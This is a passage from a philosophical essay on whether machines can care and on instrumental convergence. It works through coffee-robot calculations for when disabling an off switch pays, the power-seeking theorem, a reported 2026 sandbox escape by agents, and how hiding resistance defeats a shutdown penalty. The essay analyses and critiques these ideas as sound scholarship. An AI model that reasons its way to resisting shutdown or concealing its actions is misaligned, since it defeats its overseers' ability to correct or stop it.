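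Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, grants that large language models now appear to meet all of these conditions except the existential one. One of Haugeland's test sentences was "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet". Lemelin reports that ChatGPT takes "it" to be the raincoat, and explains that a wet bathtub would be no reason to leave the coat there. But on the view he defends, a program that does not care about anything is not even reading the text. Making the program larger or adding components would not be enough to change this, because he thinks caring changes what the other abilities are and is not just one more ability added to them.

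### A way of life that can fail

In later work Haugeland explained caring in terms of commitment, starting from the question of how a thought can be about anything. A street map is about a city only because people make it and use it that way. Haugeland held that such borrowed meaning must ultimately come from beings whose thoughts are about things in their own right. A thought can be about a thing only if it can be wrong about it, so someone must hold the thought to the standard of being right and care whether it fails.

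Haugeland's main example is science. Scientific theories rule out some possible experimental results, so scientists who rely on them are taking a risk. When a forbidden result turns up, a scientist ordinarily looks for a mistake or a missing factor until theory and observation agree. Haugeland calls this ordinary responsibility and thinks it drives most research. But sometimes the conflict persists despite great effort, and the scientist has to face the possibility of having to "give the whole thing up".

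Suppose a chemist in the 1780s has taught for twenty years that burning substances give off phlogiston. Metals get heavier when he heats them strongly in air, which is odd if something is leaving them. He checks his scales, repeats the experiment with purer metal, and wonders whether phlogiston could weigh less than nothing, as some of its defenders suggested. Meanwhile, Antoine Lavoisier's rival theory, that the metal takes up a gas from the air, explains more and more. If the chemist is committed to his theory, he will not drop it at the first bad reading, but he is not really testing it unless some results would make him give it up.

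By now, more is in doubt than a single claim about metals. The chemist's lectures, his apparatus and the problems he sets his students all presuppose phlogiston, and so does his idea of what it is to be a good chemist. Lemelin connects caring with past, present and future, which fits this case. If the theory fails, that calls into question the trade the chemist inherited, the weighing that absorbs him today and the kind of person he is trying to become.

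Haugeland took Heidegger's "death" to mean the collapse of the self-understanding by which someone lives. Heidegger had other words for the biological end of an organism. A chemist who gives up phlogiston can no longer understand himself as a phlogiston chemist, but he goes on living. If he died of a fever while the theory was thriving, his colleagues would carry on the same kind of chemistry without him. Other readers think Heidegger's idea of death has more to do with ordinary mortality, but Haugeland's account does not depend on which reading is right.

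Haugeland's account seems to ask too much. A cook who thinks the soup is too salty surely has a thought about soup, even if she has never faced the collapse of her way of life. Haugeland allows for this by requiring the deeper kind of responsibility only "at least sometimes and in some people", so perhaps the cook can rely on others in her community to take it. But a language model learns from the writings of the same community, so Haugeland needs a reason why the community's responsibility supports her thoughts and not the model's outputs. He could answer that the cook cares about the soup and the model does not.

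### Bacteria, rabbits and machines

Enactivists hold that sugar matters to a bacterium because the cell's existence is precarious. On Haugeland's account, the cell can die but has no stakes of the relevant kind, because it has no self-understanding that could collapse. Dreyfus's rabbit is an intermediate case, because things are significant to it, though not in the way they are to us. Haugeland thought that, so far as we know, only human beings have thoughts that are about things in their own right.

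He does not mention metabolism in his account of commitment. A machine would qualify, whatever it was made of, if it could hold itself to standards and had a way of life that could fail by them. Dreyfus, too, asked for a *model* of a human body, which need not be living tissue. Rousse (2025), in *Care at the Edge of Automation*, links care more closely to biology, suggesting that our propensity to care is "likely grounded" in our being fragile, social and mortal. But mortality might explain how people came to care without being part of what caring is.

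Haugeland was nevertheless "quite confident" that computational machines could not take responsibility in his sense. He said a person can refuse to follow a rule, whereas a computer has to execute whatever program has the highest priority. One might reply that a person who refuses on grounds of conscience is also following a higher-priority rule. Haugeland called that idea "absurd, and even vile", but that does not refute it. He also compares a person's behavior with a computer's underlying mechanism. A chatbot can refuse a user's request while its hardware executes every line of code, just as a person can refuse an order while every neuron obeys the laws of physics.

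"Perish" has two senses in the stakes argument. Most enactivists hold that a self perishes when the processes that produce it stop, while Haugeland holds that it perishes when its way of life becomes impossible to continue. Both sides believe that present-day AI systems have no self of the relevant kind. If they are right, switching one off would not be a death in either sense.

### Competence and understanding

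Dreyfus quoted the psychologist N. S. Sutherland, who called hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain "parochial" drives, meaning that one could imagine a complex system behaving intelligently without any of them. Dreyfus answered that our bodily needs give us our sense of the task at hand. So he expected a machine without needs like ours to be incompetent in open situations, where nobody has settled in advance which facts matter.

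This is an empirical prediction that could turn out to be false. In 1972 Dreyfus judged further significant progress in AI to be "extremely unlikely". Twenty years later he called symbolic AI a failure but conceded that nobody had proved it impossible.

This prediction is the part of Dreyfus's and Haugeland's work that matters most for AI risk, because it would support the bridging premise: machines to which nothing matters would be too incompetent to pursue goals dangerously. Dreyfus was more worried that people would come to think of themselves as machines. He wrote, "Our risk is not the advent of superintelligent computers, but of subintelligent human beings."

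The rat story originally supported claims about both competence and understanding. Haugeland thought that a translator with no sense of self would not understand the story and so could not reliably choose the right German word. If a program does reliably choose the word for "bashful", the claim about competence is false for this case, but one can still argue that the program chose correctly without understanding the story. Lemelin takes this position about language models in general. He writes that human and machine understanding of language now appear functionally equivalent in many respects, and he looks for the difference in the language user's way of being.

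We cannot use a claim about understanding to predict how a machine will perform if the claim is compatible with any level of performance. We can know that an agent does not understand the word "delete", in Haugeland's sense, without knowing whether it will delete the files. To conclude from Haugeland's claim that the agent is safe, we would have to add that a machine without understanding will be incompetent, which is very close to Dreyfus's prediction.

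The claim about understanding might still imply one limit on performance. If giving up a whole framework takes the deeper kind of responsibility, a machine might solve problems within a science but never start a scientific revolution. Dreyfus similarly argued that sorting through data with a fixed goal could never account for such changes. But a machine would not be safe just because it couldn't question its own framework. Rousse gives the frightening example of a paperclip-making AI that cannot ask why its goal matters.

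## How self-preservation follows from other goals

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture he gave in Memphis in March 2008, predicts that a chess-playing robot will try to stop people from unplugging it, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, unless its designers are very careful. Omohundro derives these behaviors from the goal of playing chess and some ability to foresee the results of actions.

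### The chess robot

Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. His argument applies no matter what the system is built from. He thinks that as such a system improves itself, it will come to act as if it had a utility function that gives every outcome a score. A system that doesn't act this way can waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay for one trip after another and end up where they started.

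Self-protection follows because the robot plays no games while it is off, so letting someone turn it off has very low utility. Omohundro recalled in 2016 that his nine-year-old nephew easily followed this argument, while some people at his lectures stood up, red in the face, to object.

An agent can have a reason to protect itself without having a full utility function. A robot that wants to play chess can't play while it is switched off, so it has a reason to avoid being shut down even if its preferences among openings are circular. This matters for language-model agents, whose preferences may not be consistent enough to fit a single utility function.

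Omohundro called self-protection a "drive", along with tendencies to acquire resources and to keep one's goals unchanged. *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) defines drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". So he allowed that a designer could remove them, though he expected this to take deliberate work.

### Bostrom's thesis

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, named instrumental convergence in 2012 and paired it with another claim, the orthogonality thesis. This thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. For example, a machine could be highly skilled at all of these and use that skill only to count the grains of sand on a beach.

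If final goals can vary so freely, we can predict little about what a machine will do from knowing that it is intelligent. Instrumental convergence would make its behavior somewhat more predictable. Bostrom argues that even someone who doesn't know an agent's final goal might guess that it will try to keep operating. He compares instrumental goals to filling out a tax return. Hardly anyone has a "drive" to do it, but people with very different aims do it because not doing it would get in the way of those aims.

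Bostrom also noticed that the reasoning does not always favour the survival of a particular machine. Suppose a company is about to delete a chess program and run an exact copy on another server. This does not set back the program's goal, since the copy will play the same chess. If the company instead keeps the program on its old server and retrains it to play draughts, the program survives but no longer pursues its original goal. Bostrom therefore considers preserving the goal more fundamental, in a sense, than preserving the agent. On the enactivist account, a bacterium differs from the chess program because an identical cell nearby does not help the one that is starving.

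### The coffee robot

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, put the argument in one sentence: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." In slides for a workshop, Russell (2017) set it beside a 1951 remark by Alan Turing, who mentioned turning off the power "at strategic moments" to keep thinking machines subservient. Russell worried that a machine with an objective has an incentive to disable the switch. In later slides, he has the robot conclude that it *must* disable its off switch, although whether it should depends on some numbers.

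Suppose the robot's planning software gives delivering the coffee a score of $V = 1$. There is a chance $p = 0.1$ that someone will switch the robot off before it arrives. The robot could prevent this by disabling the switch, but the time and battery used would lower the score by $c = 0.02$. If someone switches it off, a replacement will finish the job with probability $q$.

If the robot leaves the switch alone, the coffee arrives either because nobody turns the robot off or because the replacement brings it. The expected score is

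$$(1-p)V + pqV.$$

If the robot disables the switch, the coffee is certain to arrive and the score is $V - c$. Subtracting one from the other, the robot gains by resisting when

$$p(1-q)V > c.$$

| | No replacement ($q = 0$) | Good replacement ($q = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Disable the switch | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Expected loss from shutdown, $p(1-q)V$ | 0.10 | 0.01 |
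| Cost of resisting, $c$ | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The robot does better by resisting if it has no replacement, and by leaving the switch alone if it has a good one. The two options are equal at $q = 0.8$. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* explains the self-preservation drive by saying that a sufficiently advanced AI will probably be the best entity to achieve its own goals, which amounts to assuming that $q$ is low.

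The calculation has no term for harm to the robot. Shutdown could mean switching the robot off until tomorrow or crushing it, and the scores are the same if the coffee is equally likely to arrive in both cases. One could add a term for an agent that values its own survival, but the robot with no replacement resists shutdown even without that term.

Suppose the robot can also leave a note for its replacement, which lowers its score by 0.001 but raises $q$ from 0 to 0.9. Leaving the note and accepting shutdown then scores 0.989, compared with 0.98 for disabling the switch. So a robot that is good at finding ways to achieve its goal will sometimes hand over the job instead of protecting itself.

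Resistance can also fail. If disabling the switch works only one time in ten, the expected gain with no replacement falls from 0.1 to 0.01, which is less than what the agent loses by trying. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, made a similar point about a possible conflict between AI systems and humanity. An AI that is less likely to win has less reason to fight, so one has to compare what it can expect from aggression and from cooperation.

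The chess robot has much more to gain by resisting, because its goal is open-ended. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes this goal as winning as many games as possible against good players. Suppose the robot wins twenty games a day and could run for another thousand days. If nothing would replace it, a 10 percent chance of shutdown reduces its expected wins by 2,000, while spending a day preventing the shutdown reduces them by twenty.

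### When stopping counts as success

The coffee robot resists because an unfinished job scores zero, but its designer can change that score. Let $W$ be the robot's score for stopping when ordered to. Assuming no replacement, leaving the switch alone is now worth $(1-p)V + pW$. If an ordered stop counts as full success, then $W = V = 1$, and leaving the switch alone scores 1 while disabling it scores 0.98, so the robot would lose 0.02 by disabling it and gain nothing. Leaving the switch alone scores higher whenever disabling it carries any deduction, whether or not a replacement is available.

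Choosing $W$ is difficult. If $W$ is 0.5, resisting is worthwhile again, because the robot loses 0.02 by resisting but avoids an expected loss of 0.05. If $W$ is 1.5, the robot does better when someone stops it than when it delivers the coffee, so it has an incentive to provoke the order to stop, perhaps by driving into people. Even $W = 1$ gives it a small incentive of this kind if fetching the coffee takes effort that stopping would save. The developers of a language model also cannot set $W$ directly. They have to train the model to treat stopping this way, and the training may not work as intended.

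Russell (2019) prefers to make the robot uncertain about what people want. In his model, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Suppose it estimates a 60 percent chance that its owner wants coffee and a 40 percent chance that she has given up caffeine. Fetching coffee is worth 1 in the first case and −1 in the second. Acting at once is therefore worth $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and the owner knows what she wants, she lets it go ahead in the first case and switches it off in the second, which is worth $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.6$ on average. The robot therefore gains by leaving her able to switch it off.

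Waiting helps only because the owner knows something the robot does not. If the robot were certain that she wanted coffee, waiting could not improve the result, and would make it worse if she sometimes pressed the switch by mistake. So this solution depends on the robot staying uncertain for as long as people might need to correct it.

### The power-seeking theorem

The coffee robot shows that one simple goal can favour resisting shutdown, but one example cannot establish instrumental convergence, which is a claim about a wide range of goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019; conference version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to make the general claim precise enough to prove.

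Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning. Each process specifies the world's possible states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function gives every state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues hold the environment fixed and look at what happens as the reward function changes.

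Suppose a robot can move freely between three rooms and can stay in any of them for good. It can also enter a shutdown station, which it can never leave. These four places have the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4, in some order. A robot that maximises its average reward over an endless future will end up in the place with reward 4. That place is the shutdown station in six of the 24 possible orders and a room in the other eighteen, so the robot avoids shutdown in three-quarters of them.

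The proof works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes shutdown the best place to end up, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the rooms gives a reward function that makes that room better than shutdown. Reward functions that favour shutdown therefore cannot be in the majority, and with at least two other places to stay, they can be in a clear minority. Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions have a property if, for every reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards have the property as lack it. They count these rearrangements without considering which ones engineers are likely to build.

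The swap requires a certain symmetry in the environment. After some states are relabelled, the options that one action leaves open must contain a copy of the options that the other leaves open. For the theorem to cover agents with any discount rate, the two sets of options must match step by step, which Turner and colleagues admit is a hard condition to satisfy. For agents that maximise long-run average reward, only the places where they can end up have to match. This condition is much easier to meet, because shutdown is usually a single state with no way out. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a wrong turn into a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while other turns keep thousands of long-run outcomes within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's own score.

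"Power" in the paper's title means the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner and colleagues measure it by averaging how well an optimal agent could do from a given state:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

where $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most discounted reward the agent can expect from state $s$ under reward function $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over being in its present state, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as the agent becomes more far-sighted. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. A state from which the agent can choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two. The agent's own existence appears nowhere in the definition.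 Shutdown scores low only because it leaves nothing to choose between.

The action that leads to more power is not always optimal. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment in which it is optimal for only about a third of randomly drawn reward functions. They prove that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown under the stated conditions. They conjecture that such policies will also accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they do not claim to have proved that superintelligent machines will seek power.

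The theorem also applies only to optimal policies, and training rarely produces one. An optimal policy takes the best available action even if nobody could have known which action that was. Turner and colleagues remark that, in this sense, there is a policy under which the reader picks the winning lottery ticket. A trained robot can act only on what it learned in training, and it may never have seen anyone use the off switch or come across the one sequence of actions that disables it. The theorem also assumes that agents see everything in their surroundings, while real agents usually see only part. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over to trained systems, but the proof doesn't show this.

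### What the argument needs

Nobody has to accept the theorem to be worried about a particular agent. The coffee-robot argument applies to any agent that meets four conditions:

- Its goal reaches past the moment of shutdown. Once the coffee is on the table, switching the robot off costs it nothing.
- It has some model of being shut down. An ordinary chess program represents the board and the clock but not its own plug, so it cannot plan to protect the plug.
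- It has some means of preventing shutdown. A robot cannot disable a circuit breaker in a locked room that it can neither enter nor influence.
- The means costs less than the robot expects to lose through shutdown. At a cost above 0.1, the coffee robot would leave the switch alone even with no replacement.

An agent can meet the second condition crudely. One that learns a video game by trial and error may come to avoid dying in the game because dying ends the supply of points, even though it has nothing like a concept of death. A robot could similarly learn to stay away from the person who switches it off.

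An agent can meet all four conditions whether or not anything matters to it. Engineers can influence each condition, for example by giving an agent short tasks or keeping the shutdown controls out of its reach. Penalties make resisting shutdown less worthwhile, but a penalty that would deter the coffee robot may be too small to deter the chess robot, which has a thousand days of games ahead.

### Gallow on random desires

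In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questions how much follows from instrumental rationality alone. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires, and uses decision theory to work out which choices she would tend to make. He finds that Sia is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve her present desires, and choices that give her more choices later. He does not find a similar bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, and he concludes that the three biases support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

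Suppose Sia has to choose between two fixed futures, and she survives in only one of them. If her desires are random, she is as likely to prefer one future as the other. She is biased towards survival only if surviving lets her make further choices. Gallow's third bias therefore partly supports the view of Turner and colleagues, since shutdown normally leaves an agent with no choices. But other features of a decision can outweigh this bias.

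One can object that nobody will build an agent with random desires. Gallow anticipated this objection in an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, where he accepted that training an agent for a task might well make it more likely to desire that task. He set the point aside to test Bostrom's argument on its own terms. In reply to a commenter, he said he had chosen the most natural probability distribution over desires, and he asked critics which one they would use instead.

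Bales and colleagues reply that the important question is which goals future systems will have, since these may not be typical of possible goals. This criticism weakens Gallow's negative results and, equally, any attempt to predict real agents' behavior from Turner and colleagues' count of reward functions. In Gallow's model, how much Sia likes one possible world is independent of how much she likes any other, however similar. But an agent with a task, such as the coffee robot, ranks a world with the coffee delivered above an otherwise similar world without it, and this regularity in its preferences gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. When we know an agent's task, it is better to calculate from that task than from goals drawn at random.

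Other philosophers have questioned different parts of the argument. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and disputes whether the existing accounts support the dangerous kind of convergence. The coffee robot example uses a simple probabilistic account, in which disabling the switch promotes delivery because it raises the chance of delivery from 0.9 to 1. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If so, a robot need not resist being retrained to make tea, though it could still have a reason to avoid being switched off while its goal was coffee.

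### Thorstad on the strength of the thesis

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts more of the basic reasoning than one might expect from a critic. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, published in June, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

1. Some things, such as power, would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
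3. They would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

The argument for existential risk needs the third claim, but Thorstad holds that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes it. He says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Similarly, an artificial agent might find power useful but have other goals that limit what it will do to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the same point with nation-states, which seek power but do not usually try to obliterate every competitor.

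In the coffee robot example, those other goals belong in $c$. If the robot's planning software gives a large negative score to injuring people, the robot will not knock over the technician to protect the switch. But this safeguard works only if the robot has such goals and gives them enough weight. The basic coffee robot has no such goals, and its 0.02 reflects only time and battery.

Those who worry about AI risk answer that training often produces the wrong goals. Thorstad discusses several examples, including a simulated agent that learned to put a bucket over its head because its reward depended on how few dry tomato plants it could see. He replies that such agents were very simple, and that language models understand much more of what people want. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already far from the best available, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure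 cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds. This is good evidence that the model can recognise an outrageous plan when someone describes it, but much weaker evidence about how an agent will act halfway through a task. Only experiments on such agents can settle what they will do when the harmful step is something as routine as editing a shutdown script.

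Thorstad also has three objections to using Turner and colleagues' theorem to support the risk argument. The first is that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, while the risk argument depends on the claim that agents would try to disempower humanity. Avoiding shutdown would help an agent that already had that aim, but it doesn't give an agent the aim. An agent could equally avoid shutdown to save the whales. Thorstad is right about this, and the theorem alone gives no reason to expect catastrophe.

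His second objection replaces the shutdown station in the three-room example with Dreamland, a set of 97 connected states in which the robot only counts sheep. The robot can move between these states but can never leave Dreamland. If we again assign different rewards at random, the highest reward is in Dreamland 97 times out of 100. By the same counting argument, most agents should now go to Dreamland and stay there, which would make the danger easy to fix. If defenders reply that a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, they can no longer draw conclusions from the number of states.

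I think this objection shows that we can't derive a probability of shutdown resistance from the theorem, because the result depends on how finely we divide up the states. But it doesn't answer the coffee robot example, because none of the 97 states contains a delivered cup of coffee. The robot scores zero in all of them, so it has as much reason to avoid Dreamland as to avoid the switch.

Third, an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Under many rearrangements of his values he would rob her, but that doesn't make it a matter of luck that he helps. His upbringing gave him his values, and he argues that training could likewise give a capable AI system values that make it prefer shutdown to harming people. That is possible, but developers also train agents to finish long tasks, and an agent that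 has learned to keep going when something blocks its way may treat an off switch as an obstacle. Which effect is stronger depends on the details of training, which the theorem does not model.

Thorstad's criticism does not refute the more modest claim that an agent with an unfinished task can have an instrumental reason to avoid shutdown. This claim is enough to cast doubt on the bridging premise, because an agent that disables its off switch has defeated an attempt to stop it, even if it has no use for power over anyone once its task is done.

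## Does a machine's indifference make it safe or dangerous?

Some people who think nothing matters to machines find this reassuring, and others find it alarming. Inman Harvey works in artificial life, a field that studies living things by building systems with some of their properties. In *Motivations for Artificial Intelligence, for Deep Learning, for ALife*, Harvey (2024) blames any robot takeover entirely on human users, since "the robots could not care less". In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, argued that this indifference is dangerous, because an AI that neither hates nor loves people may still destroy them to use their atoms for something else.

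A machine may be indifferent to its own continuation, to what happens to people, or to whether its task is worth doing. People who find indifference reassuring mostly have in mind indifference to the machine's own continuation, while those who find it alarming are thinking of indifference to people and to the task's worth.

### Algorithms in a small world

The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger makes the most thorough case for safety. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), he compares organisms with algorithms and concludes that an unaligned, autonomous general intelligence running free of its computing environment is "extremely unlikely". He lists seven abilities that general intelligence requires. He thinks researchers can formalise three of them: reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning. The other four are common sense, setting one's own goals,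 coping with ambiguity, and finding new ways to represent what one knows. He argues that algorithms lack these because of how they differ from living things.

One difference between organisms and algorithms, which Jaeger stresses as enactivists do, is that organisms produce themselves. An organism has to work to persist, while an algorithm that is stored, erased and loaded again performs as it did before.

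Another difference is embodiment. In a cell, genes specify enzymes, and some of those enzymes read and copy the genes. The enzymes fold into working shapes only in chemical conditions that the whole cell maintains, so nobody could separate the cell's program from the machinery that runs it. Engineers designed computers to keep the two separate, so that the same hardware can run almost any program. A program therefore affects the world only through its users, or through motors and other devices that others have connected to it. To escape this limit, Jaeger says, a program would have to produce its own hardware to suit its own goals, and nobody knows how to build such a system.

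He also holds that algorithms operate in what the statistician Leonard Savage called a small world, where every problem has a defined starting point, a defined target and a limited set of routes between them. Suppose a program manages a warehouse's stock, and its world consists only of quantities, prices and delivery dates. If a pipe bursts one night and the staff write off the ruined goods, the program orders more, even though the building is flooded. A night watchman would have noticed the water even if nobody had told him to look for burst pipes.

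A programmer could add a variable for flooding, but endless other things might go wrong. This is Dreyfus's problem of relevance again, and Jaeger argues that no algorithm can solve it. To decide what is relevant, the program would have to search through the possibilities, but it cannot do that until something has narrowed them down to the relevant ones.

Jaeger still expects AI to cause harm, but through people who use narrow AI systems badly or deceptively, and he calls regulation urgent.

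His argument about goals is a weaker reason to think machines are safe than it seems. He grants that an algorithm can have a purpose, choose between tasks without direct human intervention, and contain a model of part of the physical world. The instrumental argument requires little more than that, because it applies equally to goals supplied by someone else. His point about embodiment is limited in a similar way. It concerns who connects a program to the world, and has little bearing on what the program can do once connected. For example, if a company gives an agent a web browser and a payment card, the agent can spend the company's money.

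In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This counts against Jaeger's expectation that algorithms will stay inside the environments people configure for them. He could fairly reply that these agents were not general intelligences and that they still depended on people for their computers and objectives. The break-in is also not evidence that anything mattered to the agents.

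The small-world argument is more serious, because it is about what machines can do. If Jaeger is right, an AI system will eventually meet a situation that its frame leaves out, and will fail there. But a system that fails may keep acting. The stock program went on sending lorries to the flooded warehouse because water was outside its frame.

Harvey reaches a similar conclusion from the history of AI. In his account, deep learning, the technique behind today's systems, owes more to cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in animals and machines, than to symbolic AI. But researchers kept symbolic AI's aim of making tools for people to use, and tools have no motivations of their own. That lack of motivation may determine who is to blame for an accident, but it doesn't determine how likely the accident is. A landmine, for example, is dangerous even though it has no motivations and the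 blame for any injury belongs to whoever laid it.

### No selection for survival

Animals struggle to survive because ancestors that did so left more descendants than their rivals. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an article for *Scientific American*, the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argue that AI has no such history. They define intelligence as the ability to gain and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, which does not determine what the goal is. Natural selection gave animals both intelligence and a survival instinct, so people expect an intelligent machine to have the instinct too. LeCun and Zador add that even in animals, intelligence does not create a desire to dominate. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while the males, who are no more intelligent, often fight over mates.

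Bostrom accepts the point about instincts. He would expect an evolved alien to have motives connected with food, injury or its young, but he thinks an artificial mind need not care about any of these. The two sides therefore agree that a machine will not inherit a fear of death, but they disagree about whether it might protect itself as a means to some other goal.

LeCun and Zador's claim that no process has selected machines for survival is easy to confuse with the stakes argument, in which an enactivist claims that machines have nothing to lose. Either claim can be false of a system while the other is true, as four examples show.

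| | Nothing to lose, for itself | Something to lose, for itself |
|---|---|---|
| No selection for survival | The coffee robot | An artificial cell that chemists have designed from scratch |
| Selection for survival | A computer worm that has copied itself, with errors, for years | A bacterium |

Versions of the worm that are harder to delete leave more copies, so the worm could become very good at resisting deletion. An enactivist would still say it has nothing at stake, because it does nothing to produce or repair the computers it runs on. The artificial cell has no ancestors, but it dies if it stops rebuilding itself. The coffee robot has neither an evolutionary history nor anything to lose, yet if no replacement is available, it does its task better by disabling its off switch. So even together, the two arguments do not rule out an agent preserving itself as a means to another goal.

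Researchers also disagree about whether machines have escaped natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues that AI systems will evolve by natural selection and become selfish as a result. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, answer that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. They compare today's AI to domestic animals, because developers choose which models to copy and prefer cooperative ones, much as breeders prefer friendly dogs. They accept that the danger would be real if AI systems "went feral" and reproduced without supervision. In a popular summary, Boudry (2025) treats a machine's evolutionary history as the one crucial thing to know before fearing it.

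Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Evolvable AI*, draw almost the same distinction, between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They report that selfish replication in open environments reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. They also worry about breeding. According to a summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where some of the team work, animal breeders have selected for traits that do not affect human control, such as milk yield in cows, whereas AI developers select for cognitive capacity, which may make a system harder to control.

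In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds to a related complaint, that developers can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour. He says breeders did the same for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. This is a good answer to the worry about ignorance, but it does not address the worry about cognitive capacity, since a breeder who kept choosing the cleverest dogs might end up with one that could work out how to escape.

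Boudry also connects evolution with stakes, but he locates the stakes in genes, whereas an enactivist would locate them in the organism's own life. He holds that real deception needs a "locus of interest" that gains from it. A moth whose wings mimic something else doesn't know it is deceiving anyone, but the genes for the pattern become more common when the trick works. A deployed language model gets no such return, so Boudry says it shows only the appearance of deception. He concedes that the appearance alone can be worrying, and the difference hardly matters to someone who acts on a chatbot's false statement.

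Language models are also indirectly connected to evolution, because they learn from the writing of evolved creatures. In an essay for Human Progress, Boudry accepts that models can imitate the lies and manipulation they find in human texts. He thinks this is reason enough not to give today's agents unrestricted access to anyone's email or bank account. A machine with no survival instinct might therefore still imitate the self-preserving behavior it finds in human writing.

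### Russell, LeCun and the missing brakes

Stuart Russell replied to LeCun and Zador in the public discussion under LeCun's post on their article. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell said that the robot will press the button however small the risk of interference, even though nobody has given it hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct. He wrote that it was "completely missing the point" to answer that nobody needs to build such emotions into a machine.

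In this example, the robot loses nothing by pressing the button, so any chance of shutdown, however small, justifies pressing it. LeCun understood the logic but thought that people clever enough to make a superintelligent machine would not be "ridiculously stupid" enough to give it an objective with no safeguards, just as nobody builds cars without brakes. He expected engineers to include a penalty for harming people and to add new terms to the objective whenever a problem came up. If that failed, they could build a specialised machine to stop the dangerous one. Zador doubted that attacking people would be a good plan even for the robot, since they might retaliate. He compared the plan to solving $X + Y = 4$ with 642 and −638, which is correct but not the natural answer.

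Russell thought designers give powerful systems the wrong objectives all the time. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook, where he was chief AI scientist, no longer tried to maximise clicks. He took this as evidence that people correct a bad objective once they see its effects, while Russell took it as evidence that a company had put a bad objective into a system that reached billions of people. Both were right about Facebook. But the engineers could change the objective because the system did nothing to stop them, so the example isn't evidence about a system that might resist.

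LeCun's confidence also rested partly on the state of AI in 2019, when he said that essentially no AI system was autonomous and that nobody had a good design for a machine that could find new strategies for an objective in the real world. This is less reassuring in 2026, when developers sell agents that make plans and change them as they go.

In his Human Progress essay, Boudry proposes a more specific safeguard, which is to give an AI goals that are conditional, limited in time, and always subject to further instructions, such as "optimize for Y only while you are running". He also suggests a clause that reduces the reward to zero if the system resists shutdown. As evidence that goals can be this limited, he notes that no chess engine resists being unplugged when it is about to deliver checkmate. This is weak evidence about agents that can read their own shutdown notice, because a chess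 engine cannot represent being unplugged.

The wording of the goal matters too. Suppose a cleaning robot starts work at noon and earns 10 points for each hour that it cleans. Its owner wants to switch it off at 5 p.m., when it will have 50 points. If it could keep going until 8 p.m. it would have 80. A reward that builds up only while the robot is running therefore gives it a reason to keep running. Boudry's zero-reward clause removes this reason if the owner always notices resistance. If the owner notices with probability $d$, then resisting is worth

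$$80(1-d)$$

on average, which is more than 50 whenever $d$ is less than 0.375. The clause works on a clumsy robot but may fail on one that is good at hiding what it does.

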